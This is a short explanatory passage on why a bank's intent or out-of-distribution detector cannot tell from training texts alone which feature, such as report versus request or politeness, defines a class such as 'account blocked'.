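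The distinction between reports and requests may survive, perhaps in an earlier layer or because of pretraining. Suppose one number in the representation records whether the customer is reporting or requesting something, and another records whether the customer is polite. The known examples about blocked accounts are all reports, and they also happen to be polite. A rude report and a polite request to freeze an account are then equally unusual. The bank wants to accept the first and reject the second, but the known examples don't show which difference matters.

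Even with a perfect representation, a detector can't always determine from the training texts alone whether a request belongs to a known class. Suppose two banks have exactly the same training texts, but only one intends its "account blocked" class to cover requests to freeze an account. That bank's classifier should accept "Please block my account", while the other bank's should reject it. Both banks would train the same classifier and compute the same score, so with the same threshold one of them would get the wrong result. A detector can use the difference in what the banks mean by "account blocked" only if someone supplies it, through a description of the class or a few labelled requests to freeze an account.
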